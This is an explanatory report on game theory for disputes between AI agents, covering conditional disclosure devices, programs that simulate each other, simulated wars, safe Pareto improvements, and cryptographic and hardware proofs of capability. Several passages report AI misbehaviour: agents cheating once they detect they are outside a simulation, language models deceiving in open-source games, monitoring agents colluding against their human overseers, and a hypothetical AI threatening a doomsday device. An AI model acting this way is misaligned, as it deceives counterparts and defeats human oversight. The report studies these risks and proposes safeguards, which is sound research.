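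The punishing agent must also hide its type from the agent it is punishing. The rival with the unpatched flaw gets 20 from the lottery and 10 from a fight it enters without knowing about the flaw, so the threat of a fight is enough to make it sign. If the other agent's device had already revealed the flaw, the rival could refuse to sign, patch the flaw and fight on even terms, which is worth 40, twice as much as the agreement. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes earlier proposed devices that reveal their owners' types unconditionally and punish anyone who does not do the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton object that this leaves the punisher open to exploitation and so supports fewer agreements. When there are more than two agents, those that keep to the plan hide their types only from the one that deviated, and still reveal them to one another because they may have to coordinate the punishment.

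### When disclosure has to be conditional

Many disputes can be settled without a binding commitment. If a strong agent can prove its strength without giving anything up or exposing anything else, unraveling may lead all agents to reveal their strength anyway. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, considers when the commitment is needed. In its example, a country with a hidden weak point could safely admit inspectors once its opponent had committed to a proportional division and to leaving the weak point alone. The country would not need that commitment if inspectors could confirm its strength without finding the weak point, so a sufficiently selective proof can replace a binding promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton suspect that AI systems may find selective proof difficult, since disclosure might mean handing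 over source code or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts.

Even an agent that can choose exactly what to reveal may prefer to reveal nothing. In another example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a village lies at the foot of a mountain and its warriors are camped somewhere on the slopes, with tougher warriors higher up. An invader wants to land its paratroopers close to the warriors, while the village wants them to land as far from its houses as possible. A village with weak warriors stays silent, because revealing a camp low on the mountain would bring the paratroopers near the houses. In the equilibrium they describe, the invader demands everything from a silent village, and the two sides fight. Some of these villages and the invader would both prefer a certain division to fighting, but if the invader offered it without verification, weaker villages would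 claim it too.

The same logic applies to other contests in which both sides use up resources. Suppose two firms bid for a good, both pay their bids whether they win or lose, and each firm's private valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and their combined payoff averages one-third. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower valuation can bid nothing and the other almost nothing, which raises the average to nearly two-thirds. The firms could also get an average of one-half without any disclosure if both bid nothing and let a coin toss decide. Conditional disclosure improves on the coin toss because the good always goes to the firm that values it more.

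### Programs that check each other

The devices in the theorem are abstract. To explain how one agent could read another's, researchers usually treat them as computer programs with open source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program because the other player's program would then defect. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

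The weakness of this solution is that it requires an exact match. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if someone from a different community wrote a slightly different version, the two versions would defect against each other. The devices in the folk theorem have the same weakness.

A program could instead try to prove what its counterpart will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its counterpart will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other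 will. Cooper and colleagues doubt that the method would suit large neural networks, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about their outputs.

Simulation requires only running the other program, not understanding it. In a design that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, a program cooperates outright with some small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and does whatever that program does. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, and so on, but sooner or later the ε chance leads one of them to cooperate outright, which ends the chain.

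DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this design to agents with private information. With two agents, their program makes two decisions:

- **Whether to reveal its owner's type.** With probability ε it reveals the type unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program, and reveals the type only if that program reveals its own and acts as the agreement prescribes.
- **How to act.** It checks whether the other program reveals its type, and punishes it if not. If the other program does reveal, it usually goes on to simulate that program's action as well, and cooperates only if that program cooperates. With a small probability it skips this last check and cooperates outright.

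Each simulation can start several more, so independent coin flips would almost never end all the branches together. The programs therefore share one random number at each level of the recursion, and the recursion stops once that number falls below ε at two levels in a row. No program can detect its level. If it could, it might cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real interaction.

The price of grounding the recursion is that a cheat sometimes gets away with it. With probability of at least (1 − ε)², neither of the first two levels triggers unconditional cooperation, and the program punishes the cheat. In the remaining cases the cheat can get at most u, the largest payoff in the game. From this DiGiovanni and Clifton derive an upper bound on the gain from deviating:

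u((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1)

With u = 100, the bound on the gain from cheating is about 2.0 when ε is 0.01 and about 10.8 when ε is 0.05. The second figure is more than the 10 that each agent saves by settling in the running example, so an ε of 0.05 is uncomfortably large, though the actual gain may be well below the bound.

A smaller ε makes the recursion deeper. The shared number takes about 420 levels on average to fall below 0.05 twice in a row, and about 10,100 levels to fall below 0.01 twice in a row. Since the number of simulations can grow exponentially with depth, a practical version would presumably have to store and reuse results. The program also occasionally reveals its owner's type to a cheat that it then punishes. An agent with a broad advantage may be able to tolerate this, but if the advantage is knowledge of a single flaw that the rival can patch, one such disclosure destroys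 it.

Cooper and colleagues later studied which outcomes simulation can support when there is no private information. If the programs share a source of randomness, simulation can support any payoffs that the players can jointly achieve and that give each player strictly more than the others could hold it to. Without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact matching can. Two agents about to fight would therefore want a source of random numbers they both trust. How to build the private-information version with neural networks is still an open question, although DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that learned strategies could replace its hard-coded decisions.

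### Copies in a sealed box

Opening an agent's source code may also expose secrets contained in it. A rival that reads the code to check the commitment device could find a weakness or the war plan before it has agreed to anything. An agent with a modular design might be able to show the part that governs its strategy and hide the part that stores its private information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest a more elaborate arrangement, in which each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can inspect each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They work out what the commitment devices would do and report the resulting actions and permitted disclosures to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions,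 so the box isn't a mediator.

In the example of the unpatched flaw, the rival's copy would see the attack and could confirm that it works. The rival itself might learn only that the agents will divide the prize 80 to 20. It could suspect from such a lopsided division that something is badly wrong with its defences, but by then it has committed to the settlement.

Both agents have to trust that the box is secure and that each copy is genuine. The problem of proving that a copy is genuine is not limited to the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent has to show that the code it shares actually governs its behavior. They presented their framework as an ideal and wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

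Later work has questioned the reliance on source code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, a 2025 paper on training agents to make commitments, argues that revealing source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible commitments. Duclaux and colleagues also consider full transparency a strong assumption, since in practice an agent may only be able to query another system, or may know little more than which company built it. In their model, each program receives a belief about its counterpart, which can range from exact knowledge to none. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibrium could sustain, and also increased cooperation in a simulated population where more successful programs became more common. This suggests that partial transparency might be useful to agents in a dispute, though a Prisoner's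 Dilemma contains no hidden strength to reveal.

Duclaux and colleagues see the cooperation they found as a problem, because they are concerned with AI agents that are supposed to check one another on behalf of humans. Cooperation between such agents would be collusion. The transparency that helps two rivals avoid a fight could also help them work together against their overseers.

Agents can still deceive each other when their code is readable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models played open-source games and behaved deceptively as well as cooperatively.

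### Agreeing on the agreement

The theorem assumes a shared prior, but this matters less for a proportional settlement, since both sides prefer such a settlement to a fight whatever the other's type. It matters more that the agents agree on how types translate into chances of winning. Suppose an agent reveals its attack and claims an 80 per cent chance of success, but the rival examines the attack and puts the chance at 55 per cent. The rival now values fighting at 35, but it has already accepted a settlement worth 20. It would not have signed if it had foreseen such a disagreement.

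An efficient equilibrium can exist alongside others. In the running example, always fighting is also an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by offering peace to a device that will fight regardless. The agents may also disagree about which peaceful equilibrium is best. Suppose a weak rival makes a single final offer to an agent that is strong with probability 0.3 and weak otherwise. Three outcomes are worth comparing.

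| Outcome | Strong agent gets | Weak agent gets | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devices: the rival offers 40, and a strong agent fights | 70 | 40 | 45 |
| Conditional disclosure, proportional division | 80 | 50 | 41 |
| Conditional disclosure, agent gets only what a fight is worth to it | 70 | 40 | 51 |

Both settlements with conditional disclosure avoid war, and both are equilibria. The rival does worse under the proportional division than it would with no devices. It accepts that division only because the agent has committed to fight if it doesn't, and a fight would leave the rival with 31 on average. The rival would prefer to commit to the settlement that gives it 51.

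If the agent commits to the proportional division and the rival to the one worth 51, neither device recognises the other as a partner, so each carries out its punishment and the two sides fight. They fight even if the agent is weak, in which case the commitment devices have caused a war that ordinary bargaining would have avoided.

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that AI systems trained independently by different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments, and that even if they can, they may aim for different efficient outcomes that are each arguably fair. The simulation-based program eases the first difficulty because it accepts any counterpart that behaves as agreed, however its code is written. But each program still needs a target to compare that behavior with, so the agents or their developers have to coordinate on a division in advance or build in some flexibility about which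 divisions they accept.

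## Could the agents simulate the conflict and accept the result?

Two agents that cannot agree on a fair division might still agree to accept the division a war would have produced. Each would describe its capabilities to a simulator that both trust, and they would divide the prize according to the result. People discussing AI online have developed this idea in some detail, much of it about when the agents should commit to accepting the result.

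### Signing before the verdict

Suppose Alice believes her forces are far stronger than Bob's, but Bob has a secret exploit that gives him an even chance of winning. If the simulator announces that Bob would win half the time, Alice will realise from that result alone that he is hiding something, and she can leave the talks to find and fix the flaw. Bob can foresee this, so he won't tell the simulator about the exploit.

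As with conditional disclosure, the remedy is for both sides to sign before the simulator receives anything. They sign a set of treaties that covers every result it could return, and the treaty that matches the actual result takes effect. Alice may still learn about the exploit, but only after she is bound by the terms for losing to it.

Alice might prefer to skip the simulator and offer Bob whatever she thinks he could win in a war. Bob will accept if she has judged his strength correctly or overestimated it, and refuse if she has underestimated it, which is the one case where they need a simulator. To stop either side from signing only the treaties it likes, the simulator can run only if both have signed treaties covering the full range of outcomes. Either side can still stay away and fight, but if the simulated war has the same odds as the real one, Alice gains nothing by doing so, because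 Bob would use his exploit in the real war instead.

How much an agent learns about its opponent depends on the form of the verdict. In the running example, suppose a strong agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the verdict is a win probability or a proportional division, the agent learns the opponent's type for certain, since 80 per cent means the opponent is weak and 50 per cent means it is strong.

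The simulator would reveal less by holding a lottery, in which it draws a single winner at the true odds and announces only the winner. The agent wins 80 per cent of the time against a weak opponent and 50 per cent against a strong one. A win raises its belief that the opponent is weak from 0.50 to about 0.62 (0.40 divided by 0.65), and a loss lowers it to about 0.29. However, the losing side gets nothing. Repeated lotteries between the same two agents would also reveal more, since five wins in a row would raise the belief to 0.91. And the agents would need a way to check that the draw was fair without seeing the odds, perhaps by replacing the trusted simulator with cryptography.

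### A game in which arbitration fails

A small game from the same online discussions seems to show that even a perfectly honest arbitrator cannot prevent war. The loser of a war hands 20 to the winner. Fighting also takes 2 from the winner and 10 from the loser, so the winner gains 18 and the loser is down 30. Bob has a secret weapon half the time, and only he knows when. Alice can audit her defences, which lowers her payoff by 3 but makes the weapon useless. She always wins unless Bob has the weapon and she has not done the audit. In that case, each side is equally likely to win and loses 6 on average.

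Bob moves first. He can attack at once, surrender the 20, or propose arbitration. The arbitrator awards Alice 20 if Bob has no weapon. If he has one, she gets nothing, because an even chance of gaining or losing 20 averages zero.

If Bob always proposes arbitration, Alice has three possible replies:

- Accepting gives her 20 half the time and 0 half the time, or 10 on average.
- Fighting without an audit gives her 18 half the time and −6 half the time, or 6 on average.
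- Auditing and then fighting gives her 18 − 3 = 15, whether or not Bob has the weapon.

Alice audits and fights, so universal arbitration is not an equilibrium. The full game has some 17 equilibria, and the two sides sometimes fight in all of them. Fourteen of these are implausible because they require Alice to be willing to turn down a surrender worth 20, more than she could get from any war. In the other three, Bob surrenders when he has no weapon and attacks when he has one. He never proposes arbitration, because Alice would take the proposal as a sign that he has the weapon and start her audit.

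One possible reply is that the arbitrator has simulated the wrong war. It assumes an unprepared Alice, while the real Alice can prepare. Suppose she could always complete her audit before any fighting began. She would then win every real war, and an accurate simulation would award her 20 every time. She prefers that to the 15 she would get by fighting, and Bob prefers losing 20 to losing 30. With the audit included, arbitration works. (The simulator would have to be careful here. It knows about Bob's weapon, but the simulated Alice must know only what the real one would know, or her audit will be unrealistically good.)

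That reply does not make arbitration work in the game as written, because Bob can attack before Alice has prepared. If he has the weapon, he expects to lose only 6 by doing so, and he would reject an award that made him lose 20. Arbitration does work if Alice commits to the original version before Bob moves, because she can then no longer answer his proposal with an audit and a war. Nobody fights, and neither agent is worse off. Bob breaks even when he has the weapon, instead of losing 6, and still loses 20 when he doesn't. Alice averages 10, compared with 7 in the three credible equilibria.

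So the game is an argument against arbitration that one side can still refuse after the other has asked for it, but it does not show that simulated settlement fails when both sides are already bound. Getting both sides to sign a binding agreement could still be difficult if each expects to move first. Alice would hold out for the 15 she could get from an early audit, and an armed Bob would accept a loss of no more than 6. A settlement only moves resources from one side to the other, so for Alice to gain 15, Bob would have to lose 15, which is 9 more than he would accept.

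### Simulating a war only after talks fail

The agents could also use simulation as a fallback, bargaining however they like and fighting a simulated war instead of a real one if the talks break down. A later research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off regardless of their original strategies. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022.

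Most attractive deals are not safe in this sense. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. In Chicken, each player does best by daring while the other swerves, and both suffer badly if both dare. Whether the $5 is an improvement depends on how Alice and Bob would have played, and a player who expects the other to swerve may well prefer to play.

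A simulated war avoids this difficulty because it has the same outcome as a real war without the losses. The two agents in the earlier example each believed they had an 80 per cent chance of winning and refused anything below 70, so no division of 100 could satisfy both. But each expects 70 from a real war and 80 from a simulated one, so both prefer the simulation. They can disagree about who would win as long as both trust the simulator to get it right.

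DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, implement safe Pareto improvements with programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a default program, which is how its owner would have bargained anyway, and a rule for replacing wasteful outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
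2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same better one, it carries out its part of the replacement. Otherwise it sticks to the default outcome.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by using such a program, provided it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

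The agents might still disagree about which replacement to use. Under further assumptions about beliefs, the same paper shows that each agent can secure at least what it would get in its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. This guarantee is valuable when conflict is worse than surrender, as in the Center's example of an AI that demands 80 per cent of the control over a successor system and sets off a doomsday device if refused. It adds nothing in the running example, where an agent's worst efficient outcome is to hand over everything, and even a weak agent facing a strong one can expect 10 from a war.

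### Cheap wars and tougher bargaining

A simulated war makes everyone better off only if the agents keep bargaining as if failure would lead to a real one. In the previous section's example, a weak rival makes a single final offer to an agent that is strong with probability 0.3 and weak otherwise. If the alternative is real war, the rival offers 40, which a weak agent accepts and a strong one rejects.

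| If the offer is refused | Strong agent gets | Weak agent gets | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real war | 70 | 40 | 45 |
| Simulated war, everyone bargains as before | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Simulated war, weak agent holds out for more | 80 | 50 | 41 |

The second row is a safe Pareto improvement on the first. But a weak agent has no reason to accept 40 if refusing leads to a simulated war worth 50 to it. When it refuses, the rival ends up with less than it had when wars were real, because the rival had been relying on the weak agent's fear of losses, which the simulation removes.

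The rival would therefore want some assurance before it joined. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions it might impose. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part. An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 per cent from every counterpart because it expects most of them to accept simulated wars, but would have demanded only 50 per cent from one it knew would refuse. If it then meets a counterpart that insists on real wars, its higher demand makes a real war more likely. Renegotiation programs meet the first condition automatically if the owners submit them simultaneously, but an owner can still write a tougher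 default because it expects simulated wars. The Center has not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

### Keeping the incentives the same

Another approach is to design the replacement so that nobody has a reason to bargain differently. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) does this with token games. The players first commit to what they will actually do after each combination of moves in a symbolic copy of their game, and then choose their moves in that copy. The commitments change each player's payoff from v to mv + b, where m is positive and nobody's payoff falls in any outcome. This rescaling leaves each player's incentives unchanged.

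In one example, two players are in a game of Chicken in which mutual daring gives each −9. One of them can also concede, a move it would never choose for its own sake but which gives the other player 8. By committing to use that move in some cases and to compensate each other, they turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Mutual daring now gives each −2, and no other outcome gets worse for either player. The approach assumes that players treat two games with the same structure alike, so someone who would have dared in the original game should also dare in the new one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally.

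A simulated war does not meet this standard because it raises the payoff from fighting but leaves the payoffs from agreed divisions unchanged. A formula of the form mv + b that leaves two different payoffs unchanged must leave all of them unchanged, so no such formula can raise only the payoff from war. Simulated conflict is therefore a safe Pareto improvement in the looser sense that DiGiovanni and colleagues use, which compares outcomes for a given pair of strategies, but simulating the conflict does not give agents a reason to keep those strategies.

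Sauerberg and Oesterheld have another device that might help. The players agree that after a bad outcome they will give away what they would have wasted, and they sell the right to receive it to an outsider in advance. In the running example, each agent would pay the outsider 10 after a simulated war, so refusing an offer would be exactly as unattractive as before. The weak rival's offer leads to war 30 per cent of the time, which makes the right worth 6 to an outsider who knows the odds. If the agents split that equally, a strong agent gets 73, a weak one 43 and the rival an average of 48. All of them do better than with real wars, and nobody has a reason to hold out. (This extends the idea beyond Sauerberg and Oesterheld, whose games have no private information.)

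The outsider must have no way to influence the agents, since it profits when they fail to agree. The agents also must not learn anything from the price, which they can ensure by leaving the money in escrow until the dispute is over. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, under mild assumptions, some version of this scheme improves on any game in which the players' combined payoff can vary between the outcomes they might plausibly reach.

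They also tested simpler schemes without outsiders on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments between the players produced improvements far more often than earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because players could use them to shift gains from one to the other.

### When agents can simulate each other

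An agent might simulate its opponent, rather than a war, to find out what the opponent will do. This could help the agent decide whether to trust the opponent's promise to accept a settlement. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the simplest version, in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn the other's move before choosing its own.

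In the paper's main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. She and the company each gain $25,000 if the AI is honest, but she loses everything if it is not. Without simulation, she expects to be robbed, so she declines. When she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the company deploys an honest AI 93 per cent of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating it. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Some dishonesty has to remain, because Alice would otherwise stop paying to simulate the AI.

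Simulation can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In another of their examples, two partners could build a successful business and keep the profits in an account whose password one of them chooses. If the other partner can easily simulate the one who chooses the password, it will discover the password and take the money, so the partner who would choose it refuses to start the business. A simulated war could fail for the same reason if it exposed an agent's hidden weak point along with the result.

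The trust result depends on predicting exactly what the simulated agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that makes its choice with a random number nobody can foresee, so simulation shows only the probability of each move. Alice gains 20 from trusting an honest AI, loses 100 from trusting a dishonest one and loses 2 whenever she simulates. After simulating, she will trust any AI that is honest more than five times in six, so the company has no reason to offer a more honest one. At that level, trusting the AI gains her too little to make up for the 2 she lost by simulating, so she does not simulate and the deal fails. It can still succeed if she has the option of trusting the AI with less. Unpredictable choices are less of a problem for a simulated war, because the simulator needs only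 the odds.

Agents could also watch a simulation of their interaction together before they act. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that a single simulation does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have seen it know that they are in the real world, where nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect. The result changes if the simulations are nested and the chain ends at random, as in Oesterheld's 2019 program. An agent then cannot tell whether it is real, and if it defects in a simulation, its real opponent may not cooperate. This is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, which makes cooperation possible but also allows very unfair outcomes.

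Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent might find a way to tell a simulation from reality. An agent that knew a war was simulated would still try to win, since a treaty depends on the result. But it would have no losses to fear, and might use tactics it would never risk in a real war, such as destroying half the prize to secure the rest. The simulated odds would then favor the more reckless side, unless the treaty also held each agent liable for the damage it did in the simulation.

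## What can cryptography and secure hardware prove about an AI system's capabilities?

Unraveling, conditional disclosure and simulated war all require evidence of an agent's strength that its rival can check and the agent can't fake. If that strength is an attack on an unpatched flaw, the agent must also provide the evidence without revealing the flaw. Cryptographers and chip makers have built several tools that partly meet these requirements, and some of them have come to need far fewer resources since 2024.

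### Fixing a fact in place

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find a second file that gives the same string. If an agent publishes the hash of a document today and the document itself next year, anyone can confirm that the agent had that exact document when it published the hash.

Anthropic used hashes this way in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes of reports on some of them, including attacks on web browsers and a phone's lock screen. They promised to publish each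 report within 135 days of telling the affected developers about the flaw.

A hash takes very little computation and hides a document as long as nobody can guess its contents. A rival could hash every score from 0 to 100 and look for a match, so an agent that wants to hide a score adds a long random number before hashing. But a hash proves nothing about the contents until the agent reveals them. Carlini and colleagues point out that their own files "could be empty". An agent could also publish a thousand hashes and later reveal only the documents that make it look capable.

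A hash is most useful in a dispute when combined with other tools. It commits an agent to a specific model, attack or test score, so the agent can't swap in a different one while proving something about it.

### Proving that a flaw exists

An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an attack works without revealing the attack. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that produces such proofs for real software. Both sides need the code of the program under attack.

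1. Cheesecloth translates the program into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer.
2. It builds a system of equations that has a solution only if this computer can run the program correctly and hit a memory error or data leak on the way.
3. The prover supplies the attack as a secret input, and the two sides exchange messages until the verifier is convinced that the equations hold.

The team tried it on three flaws that were already public. A flaw in a small image converter took under four minutes to prove, and one in the video library FFmpeg took 82 minutes. The largest was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. Proving it took almost 37 hours and required the two sides to exchange 460 GB of data.

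The verifier learns the type of flaw, an upper limit on the number of steps needed to trigger it, and which program contains it. Knowing the program may now be enough to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings. A rival with a similar model might need to know only that there is a flaw to find. The agent could require the rival to sign a settlement before seeing the proof, or try to hide which program is flawed. Cuéllar and colleagues mention an earlier protocol, Stack, that could prove that one of many pieces of code is flawed without revealing which one, but its developers tested it only on pieces of up to 50 lines.

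The proof also covers only a program's code, and the flaw may be unusable if the rival runs a patched version or keeps the program behind other defences. Not every memory error lets an attacker take control. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to turn into a working attack.

### Proving a test score

A single flaw says little about an agent's general ability, for which a test score might be better evidence. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, show how the owner of a secret model can prove its score:

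1. The owner publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
2. The owner runs the model on each test question and proves that a model with that hash gave that answer.
3. The owner publishes all the proofs together, or makes one further proof that reveals only the overall score.
4. Anyone who later receives an answer from the model can challenge the owner to prove that it came from the same weights.

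In 2024, proving a single inference by a toy language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes. For such a model, one inference produces one token (a word or part of a word). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that proving is slow because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, using a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. The verifier has much less to do. Most of a language model's work is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2<sup>n</sup> terms in n short rounds of random questions. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds to check, but the prover still has to process every term.

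Proving times have since fallen sharply. In late 2025, *DiFR* repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumed a new proof for every token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6 cents. Across the models tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a far larger model and hides its weights.

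| Model | Parameters | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (South and colleagues, 2024) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| Llama 2 (zkLLM, 2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 (Sable, 2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve, 2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1 second for about 111 tokens, in batches | Yes |

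The systems differ in hardware, security level and what they prove, so the times are only roughly comparable. For example, a FlashProve proof by default confirms only the last token of each 1,024-token passage. Sable confirms a whole reply, but its proofs leak a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

Other proof systems make different trade-offs between speed and secrecy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, aims to hide a model's private reasoning and instructions as well as its weights, which an agent demonstrating an attack would want. But it took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not finished proving that the fastest version hides everything it should. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026),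 the prover commits to a whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker and the proof exposes some of the model's weights and internal values.

A test of fighting ability might be much longer than these examples. For instance, an agent might generate 10 million tokens while trying to break into a copy of a defended network. If Sable's proving time and cost grew in proportion to the number of tokens, proving them would take one graphics processor about 2.6 days and cost about $156, which is trivial next to the stakes of a serious conflict. It would also require about 2,400 proofs, roughly an eighth of the number that would expose the model's weights.

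That proves only that the model wrote those tokens. To show that the attack worked, the agent would also have to prove how the network's computers responded. Cheesecloth's Heartbleed proof covered about 10 instructions per second. At that rate, proving one second of work by a processor that executes a billion instructions per second would take about three years. Newer tools for proving that a program ran correctly are much faster, but proving what the network's computers did could still take more computation than proving what the AI did.

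Sable's proofs also apply to text that the verifier can read, so the rival would see the attack. South and colleagues' further proof would keep the attack hidden because it reveals only the score. They say this proof is straightforward for multiple-choice questions but much harder for code that the model has to write and run.

The agent could game the test. If it knows the questions in advance, it can train on them, so the rival should choose them after the agent has published the hash of its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is designed for checks on inputs that an auditor chooses. It estimates a time of about two minutes for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, by adding up separately measured operations. An agent might also repeat an attempt until it got lucky. Sable prevents this by deriving the model's random choices from a number that the verifier supplies. Even then, as South and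 colleagues put it, the proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### Running the test inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids the computation needed to prove each step. The chip runs a program in isolation, encrypts its memory, and signs a certificate stating which program it ran. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use one to test a secret model with a secret test. The model's owner and the auditor each check the chip's certificate, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The program runs the test and releases only the overall score and a certificate that ties the score to the hashes of the model and test.

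Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about 100 times as long, mostly because the protected hardware they chose has no graphics processors. *Conditional Recall* cites a slowdown of no more than 7 per cent on Nvidia chips with built-in protection. A whole simulated attack, including the target network, could run in such an environment at close to normal speed, so this is the most practical way to run a long test today.

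Protected hardware could also let a rival examine an attack without keeping what it learns. *Conditional Recall* starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox that a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. A human can't prove that they have forgotten something, but a copy of an AI agent inside protected hardware can be built to prove it. The hardware could therefore serve as the sealed box that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed, and erase what the rival's copy has learned if the copy doesn't accept a settlement.

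In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Matthew Stephenson and colleagues apply a similar idea to inventors and investors. Instead of relying on the usual non-disclosure agreement, the two sides use AI agents inside protected hardware to decide whether to disclose an invention and what to pay for it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest capping the agents' spending because the agents may make mistakes.

All of this depends on the hardware keeping data secret. Researchers have extracted data from protected chips by measuring how long operations take and which parts of memory a program uses. The agents in a dispute may be unusually good at finding such weaknesses, since breaking into computers is one of the ways they would fight. Mythos Preview has found a flaw in software that cloud providers use to separate customers' programs, but could not turn it into a working attack.

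### Computing the division without sharing the scores

Suppose that a tester whom both agents trust has scored them from 0 to 100, and neither wants to show the other its score. With secure multi-party computation they can still divide the prize according to the two scores. A scored 85 and B scored 62. They agree that A's chance of winning is 50 per cent plus the difference in scores (up to a maximum of 100), and that they will divide the prize of 100 in that proportion, with A's share rounded to the nearest of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. One standard protocol, known as a garbled circuit, would go as follows:

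1. The tester adds a long random number to each score, publishes a signed hash of the result, and gives the score and the random number only to the agent they belong to.
2. Both agents sign an agreement to accept whatever division comes out.
3. A writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, which pass 0s and 1s along wires. A replaces the 0 and the 1 on each wire with random code words, and encrypts each gate so that one code word per input unlocks only the matching output.
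4. A sends B the scrambled circuit and the code words for A's own score and random number. B collects the code words for its own through a procedure called oblivious transfer, which hides B's choices from A and prevents B from taking the code words for any other score.
5. B works through the circuit. It first checks both scores against the published hashes, then calculates and reveals the division, which is 70 to A and 30 to B.

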